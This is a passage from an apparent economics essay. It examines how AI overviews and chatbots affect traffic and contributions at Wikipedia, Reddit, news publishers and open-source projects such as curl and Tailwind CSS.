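Researchers can measure the loss from the publisher's side on Wikipedia, because the Wikimedia Foundation releases monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English articles with their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024. Google began showing American users AI overviews in May 2024, but most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries where Google did not introduce them by default until 2025. The study matched about 500,000 English articles with German ones and 531,000 with French ones.

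After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 per cent relative to the French ones. That is a loss of about 100 million visits a month, out of roughly 1.95 billion that the English articles would otherwise have received. The total loss of page views could be larger, because someone who arrives from a search engine may go on to read other articles.

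These percentages are much smaller than the reduction in the experiment, partly because overviews could not have affected most of the visits. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The counts also include visits from other search engines, and Google showed overviews for only some searches. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits would have fallen by about 13 per cent. The actual American decline was probably smaller, since Google extended overviews to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024.

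The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. An earlier version of the study put the fall at about 15 per cent, a figure that Xu and colleagues still cite. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives 16.5 per cent. Visits to the language editions may also have diverged for unrelated reasons. If this divergence was much more than a third of the largest monthly divergence before May 2024, the study could no longer rule out an effect of zero. Seasonal differences such as school holidays could cause some divergence, since the study has only thirteen months of data. The experiments do not have this weakness and also show fewer visits, which makes the finding more convincing.

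### More discussion on Reddit

Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities on particular topics, seems to have benefited from AI Overviews. Google doesn't let overviews cite sexually explicit material, but its ordinary results still list Reddit's adult communities, so Zhang and colleagues compared these communities with the rest of the site.

The study covered 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0 per cent relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 per cent. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest percentage gains. There was no clear change in the number of new posts, so the extra comments may have gone to existing discussions.

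Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the kind of material Reddit holds. A gardener can learn from an overview why tomato leaves curl, but someone deciding whether to take on an allotment may want to read about other people's experiences and ask questions. Communities built around advice, opinions and personal experience gained 2.3 times as many extra comments as those built around facts.

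Reddit also stood to gain more from overviews than Wikipedia did. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit is among the sources that overviews cite most often, although it does not usually rank near the top of ordinary results. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had more visits to lose and less to gain from another link.

Adult communities are an imperfect comparison because almost none of their participants post elsewhere on Reddit. The November 2024 US presidential election, for example, could have increased discussion in general communities but not in adult ones, which would make the effect of overviews look larger than it was.

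The benefit may also depend on overviews leaving some questions unanswered. In August 2025 Google completed the worldwide release of AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions. The additional gain in comments in advice and experience communities then disappeared, and the additional gain in the number of people commenting shrank by 59 per cent. Apparently, people had less reason to join a discussion when they could ask the AI more questions.

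### Chatbots and the use of search engines

Chatbots send few visitors to websites, and they may also lead people to use ordinary search engines less. Shi and colleagues examined both effects in the browsing records of American households between October 2024 and July 2025, when OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT.

Over those ten months, 74 per cent of the households that used ChatGPT on a computer had no recorded visit from it to an outside website, compared with 10 per cent for Google. ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visitors than Google did to reference works, academic sites, software tools and sites for programmers. It sent a smaller share to sites that depend on advertising, which most need visits.

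After households started using ChatGPT, they at first used Google, Bing and Yahoo slightly more. Five to seven months later, their searches had fallen by about 39 per cent of the earlier average, relative to households that had not yet started using it. The households chose when to start, so some of the fall may have other causes, such as a new job or the end of a course.

In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. This offers a cleaner test, because households did not choose the date. Existing users' overall use of search engines did not detectably change. Households that had searched relatively little before cut their searches by 36 per cent, but the heavier searchers, who accounted for most of the traffic, did not cut back. These estimates may understate the effect today, because people now use chatbots for search far more. OpenAI reported in November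 2026 that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google.

### Whether publishers produce less

Apart from the counts of Reddit comments and posts, these studies measure visits, not how much people create. A site that loses a third of its visitors might publish as much as before, or it might close.

Wikipedia sells no advertising, but lost visits cost many other publishers money. Xu and colleagues report that at least half of the pages that overviews cite carry display advertising. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that such pages earn about $9 to $31 per thousand views. At those rates, losing 1,000 page views a day would cost a blog roughly $3,300 to $11,200 a year. That could be most of what a part-time writer earns from the blog, but it would hardly matter to a national newspaper.

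*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, mentioned earlier for its findings on blocked crawlers, is one of the few studies to examine what publishers produce. It compares the web pages of 30 large news publishers with those of 100 large retailers before and after ChatGPT's release. Publishers did not respond by producing more text. The parts of their pages marked in the code as articles or sections fell by 31 per cent relative to the retailers, while interactive features such as buttons and forms rose by 68 per cent. The number of new article URLs also fell moderately.

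This is weak evidence that publishers wrote less. The 31 per cent fall narrowly misses statistical significance after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. A publisher can also reduce the number of article markers by redesigning its front page, without cutting any stories. Job advertisements for writers and editors declined more slowly than those for other roles, so newsroom hiring did not collapse. The study also focuses on the period before Google introduced AI Overviews, when search traffic to publishers was still stable.

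Publishers have lost much more search traffic since then. Axios reported in *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) that page views from Google Search fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025 across thousands of sites that use the analytics company Chartbeat. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots still supplied less than 1 per cent of page views. Small publishers had the heaviest losses, which is consistent with what happened in Spain, where small outlets had depended most on readers discovering them. But the Chartbeat figures have no comparison group, so changes in Google's rankings or in readers' habits could explain part of the fall.

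Some publishers have cut back or closed. The travel blog The Planet D lost 90 per cent of its traffic after overviews were introduced, and then shut down, according to Xu and colleagues. Business Insider cut 21 per cent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, as UCLA Anderson Review reports in *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Overviews cannot explain the whole fall, because about two of those three years came before they were introduced. These cases show that losing readers can reduce or end creation, but they don't show how often this happens or whether new sites opened over the same period.

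A better test would compare the amount of original reporting at publishers that have lost much of their search traffic since 2024 with the amount at similar publishers that have lost little. Counting articles would not be enough, because a publisher can keep filling its pages while reporting less, as newspapers did after losing advertising to Craigslist, and AI-written text now makes that cheaper.

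## Volunteers and their audience: Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors earn nothing from readers, so they lose no income when readers stay away, unlike a blogger who lives on advertising. Losing readers could still reduce editing if editors write partly to be read, or if new editors start out as readers. Economists have traditionally expected the opposite, that volunteers contribute more when their audience is smaller.

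### What free-rider theory predicts

As in Gans's model of Stack Overflow, volunteers may hold back when they expect someone else to do the work. An editor who notices that the article on her local railway has no history section may leave the gap for others. If most of the people who might have filled it lose access to the site, she has more reason to write it herself.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a large readership gives an editor good reason to expect that somebody else will do the work. Readers who would never edit don't affect this expectation. By this reasoning, the remaining editors should write more when the audience shrinks.

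The prediction reverses if she writes mainly for the satisfaction of being read, because losing readers then lowers her reward.

### China's block

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still write for the Chinese-language edition, but they had lost much of their audience. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) examines how much these people wrote before and after the block.

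Readership and contributions often rise together without one causing the other, so most comparisons between them are misleading. An earthquake, for example, brings both readers and editors to the same article within hours. The block was a better test because a government decision changed the size of the group, while people outside mainland China had as much knowledge and free time as before.

Those people cut their contributions by 42.8 per cent on average. Those who placed more value on the social benefits of taking part cut back more. Zhang and Zhu conclude that these benefits grow with the amount a person contributes and the size of the group, so people have less reason to write for a smaller group. Any extra motive to do the work mainlanders no longer could was too weak to offset this.

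But the block removed fellow editors as well as readers. An editor in Taipei lost people who had corrected her articles, argued with her and started pages that she could expand. *Network Positions and Contributions to Online Public Goods*, by Zhang and Wang, used the same block and found that an editor's contributions depended on their position in the network of people who edit the same articles. Part of the 42.8 per cent may therefore be due to the loss of fellow editors. Some contributors may also have doubted that a blocked site had a future, but that alone would not explain why people who valued the social side reacted most.

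### Growth under free reuse

Wikipedia opened in January 2001 under terms that let anyone, including companies, copy its text for free. Search engines put extracts on their results pages, and voice assistants read passages aloud. Reuse sometimes sent people to the source. Google's voice assistant used Cleopatra as an example of something to ask about, which inflated visits to her article so much that *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) left it out of its list of the most-viewed pages. Historically, nearly 90 per cent of Wikipedia's visitors arrived through Google, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27.

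English Wikipedia grew from about 400,000 articles at the start of 2005 to 3 million in 2010 and 6.9 million in 2025. Growth slowed steadily, from about 520,000 articles a year in the late 2000s to about 200,000 a year between 2020 and 2025. In March 2026, Wikipedia's statistics page listed an average of about 500 new articles a day, or about 180,000 a year. Most of the slowdown therefore came before chatbots, and there has been no sudden drop since.

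Wikipedia has more than 66 million articles across all languages, but people have written less than that total suggests. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-most articles but relatively few active users. Lsjbot, a program built by the linguist Sverker Johansson, created articles there and in the Swedish edition. The Cebuano edition grew from almost nothing in 2010 to 5.3 million articles in 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

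Commercial encyclopedias declined over the same period. American sales of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* peaked at about 120,000 sets in 1990, then collapsed as families bought computers and got Microsoft's *Encarta* on a cheap disc. Wikipedia later offered an encyclopedia for free. Microsoft closed *Encarta* in 2009, and Britannica stopped printing its encyclopedia in 2012, after 244 years, though it still publishes online. Wikipedia had copied some articles from Britannica's 1911 edition, whose copyright had expired, but it did not need to copy the current edition to take its customers, much as Craigslist had taken customers from newspapers.

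Total encyclopedic writing still rose. Britannica's last printed edition had roughly 40 million words, and English Wikipedia has more than 5 billion. Britannica paid its staff and printers by selling sets for more than $1,000, so it could not afford a page on every minor railway. Wikipedia's volunteers worked without pay, and hosting an extra page cost almost nothing. Paid encyclopedic writing shrank, including articles commissioned from well-known experts, but the number of human-made, openly available articles grew enormously.

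### Why editors left after 2007

The number of active editors began to fall while Wikipedia was still becoming more popular. ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'* gives a peak of 54,510 people making at least five edits a month in March 2007. Robertson (2013), in *Why are editors leaving the world's biggest encyclopedia?*, puts the 2007 peak slightly lower, at 51,000, and the number in the summer of 2013 at 31,000, a fall of 39 per cent.

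The best-known explanation comes from Aaron Halfaker and colleagues, in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013). As Wikipedia became famous, it attracted vandals, and its volunteers responded with stricter rules and with software that let them undo a bad edit in seconds. Halfaker and colleagues judged the quality of newcomers' early edits by hand and found that the share of well-meaning newcomers had hardly changed, but that volunteers had become more likely to reject their work. Newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. Newcomers also found it increasingly hard to change the rules.

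Other factors probably contributed to the decline. For example, Wikipedia already had articles on subjects like France and photosynthesis by 2007, so beginners had fewer easy subjects to start on. But a loss of audience cannot explain the decline, because the audience was growing.

Wikipedia kept growing despite the decline in editors, partly because those who stayed did more. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 25 years of English Wikipedia and found that monthly edits to articles had fallen by 55 per cent from their peak around 2007, while the number of people making them had fallen by 69 per cent. These figures imply that the average editor now makes over 40 per cent more edits. The most active 1 per cent do a growing share of the work on articles.

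These percentages may be unreliable. The study gives the total number of edits as 18.2 billion, but the rate on Wikipedia's statistics page, just over two edits a second, implies a total of only about 1.6 billion. The study also leaves out 233 million edits by people without accounts as a negligible 1.3 per cent of the total, but they would be about 15 per cent of the lower figure.

### Human readers in 2025 and 2026

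In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024, and blamed generative AI and AI summaries in search results. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, attributes part of the loss to Google's AI Overviews, but notes that Google disputes the use of search referrals to measure it.

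Henner (2026), in an essay also called *Wikipedia at 25*, calculates that page views have fallen by 9 per cent since 2016, while the internet has grown by 83 per cent. Together, the two figures suggest that readership was roughly level until 2024 and has mostly fallen since. Henner, a former chair of the foundation's board, regards even level readership as a failure, because so many more people were online.

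The losses differ by subject. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, published an analysis of 5,000 articles on core encyclopedic subjects. Between January 2016 and March 2026, views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell by 43 to 85 per cent. Views of biographies and geography articles fell by less than 10 per cent in half of the eight languages examined. The ranking of subjects was almost the same in all eight, so the cause is unlikely to be a problem with one edition.

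Mathematics may have lost so many readers because a chatbot can explain a theorem at whatever level a student asks for. But the comparison starts almost seven years before ChatGPT's release, so some of these readers may have left earlier for videos or other websites. Core subjects also leave out much of what people read on Wikipedia. Almost a third of the articles that topped the English edition's monthly rankings between 2015 and 2025 were about films or television programmes.

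### Articles that ChatGPT can imitate

If AI answers discourage editors, the effect should be strongest on articles that a chatbot can replace. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for this effect in 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020. They asked GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write an encyclopedia article from each title, and scored how similar in meaning it was to the real one. They then compared the more similar half of the articles with the less similar half in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

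In their first six months, the similar articles lost about 29,000 views and seven edits a month relative to the others, though chance could produce a difference in edits that large more than one time in twenty. For articles older than ten months, the effect on views persisted, while the estimates for edits were close to zero. ChatGPT therefore seems to have changed what people read more than what they edited, at least in its first year. Lyu and colleagues note that contributors may react more slowly than readers.

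The word "lost" is also slightly misleading. Once Lyu and colleagues had allowed for factors such as length, views and edits of the similar articles barely changed after ChatGPT's release. The gap opened because activity on the dissimilar articles increased. ChatGPT may have held back growth that the similar articles would otherwise have shared. Alternatively, there may by chance have been more sudden events in 2023, which attract many readers and editors and which a chatbot could not have described.

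The newest articles raise a further problem. GPT-3.5 was trained on text written up to September 2021, so any article less than six months old when ChatGPT appeared was newer than the model's knowledge. The model could write something similar to such an article only if the subject predated the article or was easy to predict. A reader looking for recent news about the subject would have got little help from ChatGPT in early 2023. Today's chatbots can search the web, so they can replace far more new articles than the ChatGPT in this study could.

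### Discussion pages and new editors

Editors also need to talk to one another. Every article has a discussion page, every editor has a message page, and other pages contain the site's rules and arguments about them. Reeves and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT's release changed activity on these pages relative to activity on the articles.

Edits to rules pages fell by 22 per cent relative to article edits, and edits to discussions about rules fell by 25 per cent. This is surprising, because editors had to make rules about a new and difficult matter, text written by language models. They argued about it for years before English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to block such text. Edits to articles' discussion pages rose by about 11 per cent relative to article edits, although the evidence for this is weak. None of these pages showed a lasting change in the trend of edits.

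The number of people who used an article's discussion page in their first month on Wikipedia rose by 43.5 per cent relative to the number who edited articles. The relative increase for editors' message pages was 52.9 per cent. These figures can rise without newcomers becoming more sociable, because the number editing articles has been falling faster than the number using other pages. Newcomers had also started to use article discussion pages more in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

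Because articles are the comparison group, the study cannot show whether AI has reduced article writing. If ChatGPT had cut edits to both articles and discussion pages by a tenth, the method would have shown no effect.

Simple counts of editors are less rigorous but cover the articles too. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan estimates that about 273,000 people edit Wikipedia each month across all languages, based on the year to mid-2025. Seets and colleagues report more than 600,000 active users from Wikipedia's statistics page, which counts accounts with at least one edit in the past 30 days. Adding up the language editions counts a person twice if they edit in two languages, which may explain part of the difference.

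The number of new active editors fell by 20 per cent between 2019 and 2024, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025), a page from the site where Wikimedia tracks its technical work. The declines began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when many people were returning to their old routines after the pandemic lockdowns. In May, June and July 2025 the number was slightly higher than a year earlier. By November 2025 several measures of contribution were also rising on Wikimedia's databases of facts and of images. So far, the fall in readers has not clearly reduced the number of people who start to edit.

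### A translation tool on Korean Wikipedia

English Wikipedia's volunteers have mostly kept language models out, but a group of Korean volunteers built their own tool around one. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, interviewed ten of the tool's users and analysed the edits made with it. The Korean edition has about a tenth as many articles as the English one but, by one editor's estimate, only 2.5 per cent as many active contributors. Translation is an obvious way to fill the gaps, but it is slow, and ordinary translation programs garble Wikipedia's codes for links and references.

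The tool, WikiVault, became available in spring 2025. An editor picks an English article, and WikiVault produces a Korean draft with the links and references in place. The editor is supposed to check the draft before publishing it. WikiVault can also draft an article from web sources when there is nothing to translate, but editors rarely used this feature because the drafts often relied on blogs and other sources that Wikipedia does not accept.

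Only 55 people, about one in 900 Korean Wikipedia editors, used WikiVault in its first ten months. They used it to create 7,607 articles, 11.1 per cent of all new articles, and to add 27 per cent of all new text. The 27 per cent probably overstates their share of the prose, since it includes references and formatting that the tool carried over from English. Even so, these volunteers greatly increased the edition's output. One of them translated an article he had been meaning to translate for two decades.

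New articles made with WikiVault were 68 per cent longer than comparable ones made without it, and nearly all of the difference remained twelve weeks later. They attracted about 30 per cent more views in their first two weeks, but by the eleventh and twelfth weeks they were getting only about half as many views as the comparison articles.

Checking did not speed up in the same way. Some editors compared each draft with the original line by line, while others published drafts immediately and planned to read them later. One editor counted 3,366 articles in the queue of unreviewed translations. Volunteers formed a team to work through them, and in February 2026 the community limited how many times a day each person could use the tool.

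Korean readers gained thousands of openly available articles, but nearly all of them repeated what English-speaking volunteers had already written. Some editors worried that Korean Wikipedia would become a copy of the English one. The amount of new text in articles with no English counterpart stayed about the same, so translation does not seem to have reduced original work. One volunteer travelled to two historic Korean towns to take photographs and collect local material, which the tool could not have done.

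Nearly 80 per cent of WikiVault's users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it. They had learned from writing and translating articles which English habits Korean editors would reject, such as calling an athlete one of the best in the world. Song and colleagues worry that if the tool takes over that work, fewer people will acquire the judgement needed to check its output. But one newcomer in the study said that he might have given up on Wikipedia's formatting without WikiVault.

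### How worrying is the loss of readers?

Zhang and Zhu's result shows that volunteers can write less when their audience shrinks, which makes losing readers more worrying than free-rider theory suggests. How much more depends on what the Chinese contributors missed after the block. If they missed working with other editors, AI answers should do less damage, because every editor can still take part. The block is a closer parallel to AI answers if what they missed was being read.

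A third possibility is that they wanted to be useful. After the block, people in mainland China could no longer get the articles at all. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot about warblers may still benefit from the birdwatcher's work on the Wikipedia article, although neither knows it. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people consume Wikipedia's content in some form, compared with 1.5 billion who read it on the site each month. The larger number is little more than a guess based on how many people use search engines, but an editor who cares about spreading knowledge could take comfort in it.

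The loss of readers has also been much smaller than in the Chinese case. Suppose the block removed half of the audience, and contributions fall in proportion to the readers lost. An 8 per cent fall in page views would then reduce contributions by about 7 per cent, or by less if the block removed more than half. Editor counts have moved by more than this for other reasons, so the effect would be hard to see, and the lack of a visible decline is weak evidence that editors don't mind losing readers. A decline should be easier to detect in subjects such as mathematics, which have lost far more of their audience.

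Zhang and Zhu studied existing contributors, but Wikipedia also needs new ones. The foundation says the most experienced volunteers, who deal with vandals and settle disputes, are not being replaced fast enough. Becoming one takes years, so a shortage of beginners today might not cause serious trouble until the 2030s.

The history of Wikipedia after 2007 suggests that the treatment of beginners can matter more than their number. Suppose 1,000 people try editing and 10 per cent stay, leaving 100 lasting editors. If 8 per cent fewer people try, 92 stay. Raising the share who stay from 10 to 11 per cent would increase that number to 101. The Wikimedia Foundation plans to give beginners personalised pages that guide them to harder tasks. It may also show editors how often other sites, such as Google and TikTok, link to the articles they work on, which would let them see some of the audience that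 no longer visits Wikipedia.

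## Open-source software in commercial products and in AI coding tools

Wikipedia's editors could stop writing without harming their careers, but many people who maintain open-source software need it for their jobs, and their employers need it too. The Financial Times app relies on more than 2,000 open-source packages, as Learner reports in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, a July 2026 article in the newspaper's magazine. Companies pay nothing for most such packages, so open-source software has for decades been subject to the kind of unpaid commercial use that people now fear from AI.

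### Why a company may share code with its rivals

In *The Magic Cauldron* (1999), Eric Raymond described open-source software as an "inverse commons" where, unlike on Hardin's pasture, "the grass grows taller when it's grazed on". Extra users are almost no burden to the programmer, and some of them report faults or write improvements that everyone can use.

This does not explain why a company would give its improvements to competitors. Raymond's answer was that keeping them private is expensive. Suppose a company fixes a fault in an open-source database. If it keeps the fix private, its engineers have to add and test it again whenever the maintainers release a new version, which happens several times a year. If that costs $10,000 a year, and getting the maintainers to accept the fix costs $4,000 once, sharing it saves the company $6,000 in the first year and $10,000 each year after. Rivals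 get the fix for free, but this matters to the company only if keeping it private would have won customers.

Sharing code can also be a form of insurance. In one of Raymond's examples, two programmers at the networking company Cisco had written software to manage its printers. They persuaded Cisco to release the code so that outside users could help maintain it if the two left.

Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, is the best-known example of companies sharing code. In 2017 the Linux Foundation reported that unpaid developers had made about 8 per cent of recent changes to the kernel, the central part of the system. Intel's employees had made 13 per cent, and its rival AMD was also among the leading contributors. Much of this work benefits the company that pays for it. Intel, for example, needs Linux to run well on its new processors. Companies have less reason to pay for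 work on a component that already does what they need.

### The value of open-source code

In *The Value of Open Source Software*, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source code from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion. They estimated that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company had to write its own version of each package it uses. The consultancy Kapernikov cites their finding that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source code did not exist.

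The second figure is larger because it counts a package once for every company that uses it. A package that costs $50,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $50,000 to the first total and $100 million to the second. The $8.8 trillion probably overstates what companies would pay if open-source software didn't exist, because a vendor would have sold the same program to many of them.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found that 5 per cent of developers created 96 per cent of this value. Companies would lose almost nothing if thousands of people stopped publishing programs that nobody uses, but the loss of a few maintainers could affect thousands of products.

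### Heartbleed

Some of these maintainers had very little support. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and about 17 per cent of secure web servers were vulnerable. At the time, OpenSSL was receiving around $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time.

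Raymond's inverse commons had failed for OpenSSL through undersupply rather than overuse, because most users never looked at its code and many did not know they were using it.

After Heartbleed, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies promised nearly $4 million over three years to OpenSSL and other neglected projects. They could have paid earlier, but each had been able to use the library for free. The money did not change how most projects work. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60 per cent of maintainers said they were unpaid.

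### Licence changes and forks

Companies that give away their software can also lose income when other companies reuse it. Elastic gave away Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data, and sold a service that ran it for customers. Amazon then sold a similar service using the same free code. Publishers fear similar competition from AI answers, which reuse their work and could take the income that pays for it.

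Four companies changed their licences to stop such competition. In three cases, other developers responded with a fork, a separate version built from the last open-source code.

| Company and software | Licence change | Response | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | No major fork, but Amazon launched a compatible database | MongoDB kept the new licence |
| Elastic, Elasticsearch | January 2021 | Amazon started the fork OpenSearch | Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024 |
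| HashiCorp, Terraform, a tool for managing servers | August 2023 | Several companies started the fork OpenTofu | IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025 |
| Redis, a database | March 2024 | Amazon, Google and others backed the fork Valkey | Redis added an open-source licence again in 2025 |

Most users could still read and run the restricted software without paying. MongoDB's licence, which Elastic and Redis also adopted as an option, requires anyone who sells the software as a service to publish the code for the entire service. HashiCorp's licence bans competing products but makes each version open source after four years.

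Cloud companies sometimes helped develop the open-source software they profited from. In the two years or so before Redis changed its licence, one programmer at Tencent, a Chinese company that sells cloud services, made nearly a quarter of the changes to the software, while Redis's own employees made about a fifth, according to Joe Brockmeier's *The race to replace Redis* (2024).

Dawn Foster, a researcher at the open-source measurement project CHAOSS, compared contributions before and after three of the licence changes. Redis had about a dozen regular contributors from outside the company before the change and virtually none in the months after it. Valkey attracted contributors from many companies. Elasticsearch and Terraform had fewer outside contributors to lose, because employees of Elastic and HashiCorp already did most of the work.

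It is unclear whether the new licences gave the companies more money to spend on development. In 2024, Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk found no clear link between such licence changes and a company's financial results. The forks kept open versions available because large companies depended on the software and could afford to develop it. A less important program might have had no fork. Counting the changes to both versions would overstate the growth in useful code, since the two teams often solve the same problems separately.

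### Downloads without visitors

AI agents create a similar problem for maintainers who earn money or reputation from direct users. Koren and colleagues' model predicts that open-source software will shrink as people switch to agents. Learner reports that in the team's experiments with six coding models, packages the models often recommended gained many downloads but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers.

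Engagement can lead to a career. Learner published a free program that traces the paths of rivers, and says its success helped secure a job at the Financial Times. Installs by agents would not have led to a job offer. But maintainers would be no worse off if downloads rose and engagement stayed the same. Agents may also download a package every time they test a program, so downloads can rise much faster than the number of people who benefit. Packages whose engagement has fallen should therefore cause the most concern.

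One of these is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, wrote in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023, although the toolkit was more popular than ever. The company behind it sells ready-made designs, which many customers discover while reading the documentation. Its revenue had fallen by close to 80 per cent, and it dismissed three of its four engineers. Wathan had expected to run out of money to pay his staff within six months, according to NativeFirst's *Open Source Is Dying and Vibe Coding Is Holding the Pillow*. He also rejected a proposal to add a version of the documentation that AI systems could read more easily.

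The 40 per cent drop in visits cannot explain the whole fall in revenue, because Wathan's figures imply that revenue per visit also fell by about two-thirds. AI may have caused some of that decline too, because a programmer who can ask an agent for a page design has less reason to buy one. But customers paid once for permanent access, so sales may also have slowed because the people most interested had already bought.

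Tailwind remains free to use, and Google and other companies offered sponsorship after Wathan described its difficulties. The toolkit survived a large loss of income, though with fewer people working on it. Smaller projects in trouble may not attract the same attention.

*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) presents less worrying evidence from GitHub Copilot, an earlier kind of AI that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot supported the programming language Python but not R, and in October 2021 the number of people with access grew from fewer than 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month. Batikas used difference-in-differences to compare 1,351 packages available in both languages. Downloads of the Python versions rose by 10.3 per cent relative to the R versions, and forks rose by 2.6 per cent. Most forks on GitHub are personal copies that programmers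 make to try out or change the code, so at least one form of engagement grew along with downloads.

The gains in new software that depended on these packages were less evenly spread. Only the quarter of packages that already had the most dependent projects gained significantly more, about one extra project every five months. Models like Copilot suggested packages in this top quarter 2.33 times as often as others. In a market of 961 packages, the increase in concentration was equivalent to losing about 28 of them. This could discourage someone from publishing a better alternative to a popular package, since the AI would seldom suggest that alternative.

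A programmer using Copilot still saw each suggestion before accepting it. Agents can choose and install packages themselves, so they may harm engagement much more than Copilot did.

### A year of AI-assisted reports at curl

Maintainers can also receive more engagement than they can handle. Stenberg says in *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that fewer than one in twenty reports of security flaws were valid before curl stopped paying for them in January 2026. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that he had asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts the next day.

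The reports then became more frequent and more accurate. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities. Doubling the number of reports and tripling the share that are right would give the maintainers about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. By May, the maintainers were receiving more than one report a day. In his post *The pressure*, which Willison quotes, Stenberg wrote that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

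Accurate reports can take more time than invented ones. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that understanding a report takes hours to days, although the fix is usually quick. AI is good at finding bugs but much worse at judging whether an attacker could use them, so someone who understands curl still has to make that judgment.

Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. Some of curl's maintainers also sell support to companies, which expect secure software, so these maintainers have a commercial reason to keep doing the work, as do the companies that contribute to Linux.

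The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the break went fine and was possibly their best decision in a long while. By October, however, about ten reports were arriving each day during the busiest period. The project began requiring people to report less serious flaws in public so anyone could help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that all the key maintainers were overloaded. The maintainers also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not the contributor used AI. These rules resemble those Ostrom found in lasting commons because they restrict how much of the shared resource each person can take.

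AI companies supplied some of the reports. In late October curl joined a free scanning service from Anthropic. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes one email in November that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. By the middle of that month the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs. The reports came with code that reproduced the problems and, in many cases, suggested fixes. Anthropic was contributing something useful to the commons, but volunteers had to spend time checking it.

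AI also brought curl more help. By late November 2026 the project had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 21 November. Fourteen people had contributed at least ten changes each, and five of them were newcomers. Many contributors used AI, and the decision to publish minor flaws had given them more problems to work on. Stenberg was spending more time on reviews, but thought the growth in contributors was good for curl. In his letter of 5 December, he wrote that AI gives many of these people the help and confidence they need.

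The flood of reports may eventually slow. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, commented on Stenberg's April post that AI was clearing a backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old. If so, maintainers have to deal with most of these bugs only once. Stenberg was less confident, because AI tools are still improving and every new feature can introduce more flaws.

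Curl has a full-time lead developer and is famous enough to attract volunteers. Developers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Git, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had also seen this trend. The poll doesn't measure how common the trend is, since developers who had seen it were more likely to reply.

### Rules for AI-written contributions

Some projects now refuse outside help. Steve Ruiz, who created the digital whiteboard tldraw, decided in January 2026 to close all changes proposed by outsiders. He told Learner that AI had destroyed the social practices around contributing. In the past, a beginner might learn about a project by fixing small problems and later become a maintainer. Ruiz saw no reason to expect that from someone who only points an AI tool at the code. The five busy newcomers at curl suggest that some AI users do keep contributing, but it is too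 early to know whether they will become maintainers.

Few projects have gone as far as tldraw. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. It found that 83.3 per cent permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9 per cent banned it. About two-thirds required substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, and nearly half required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

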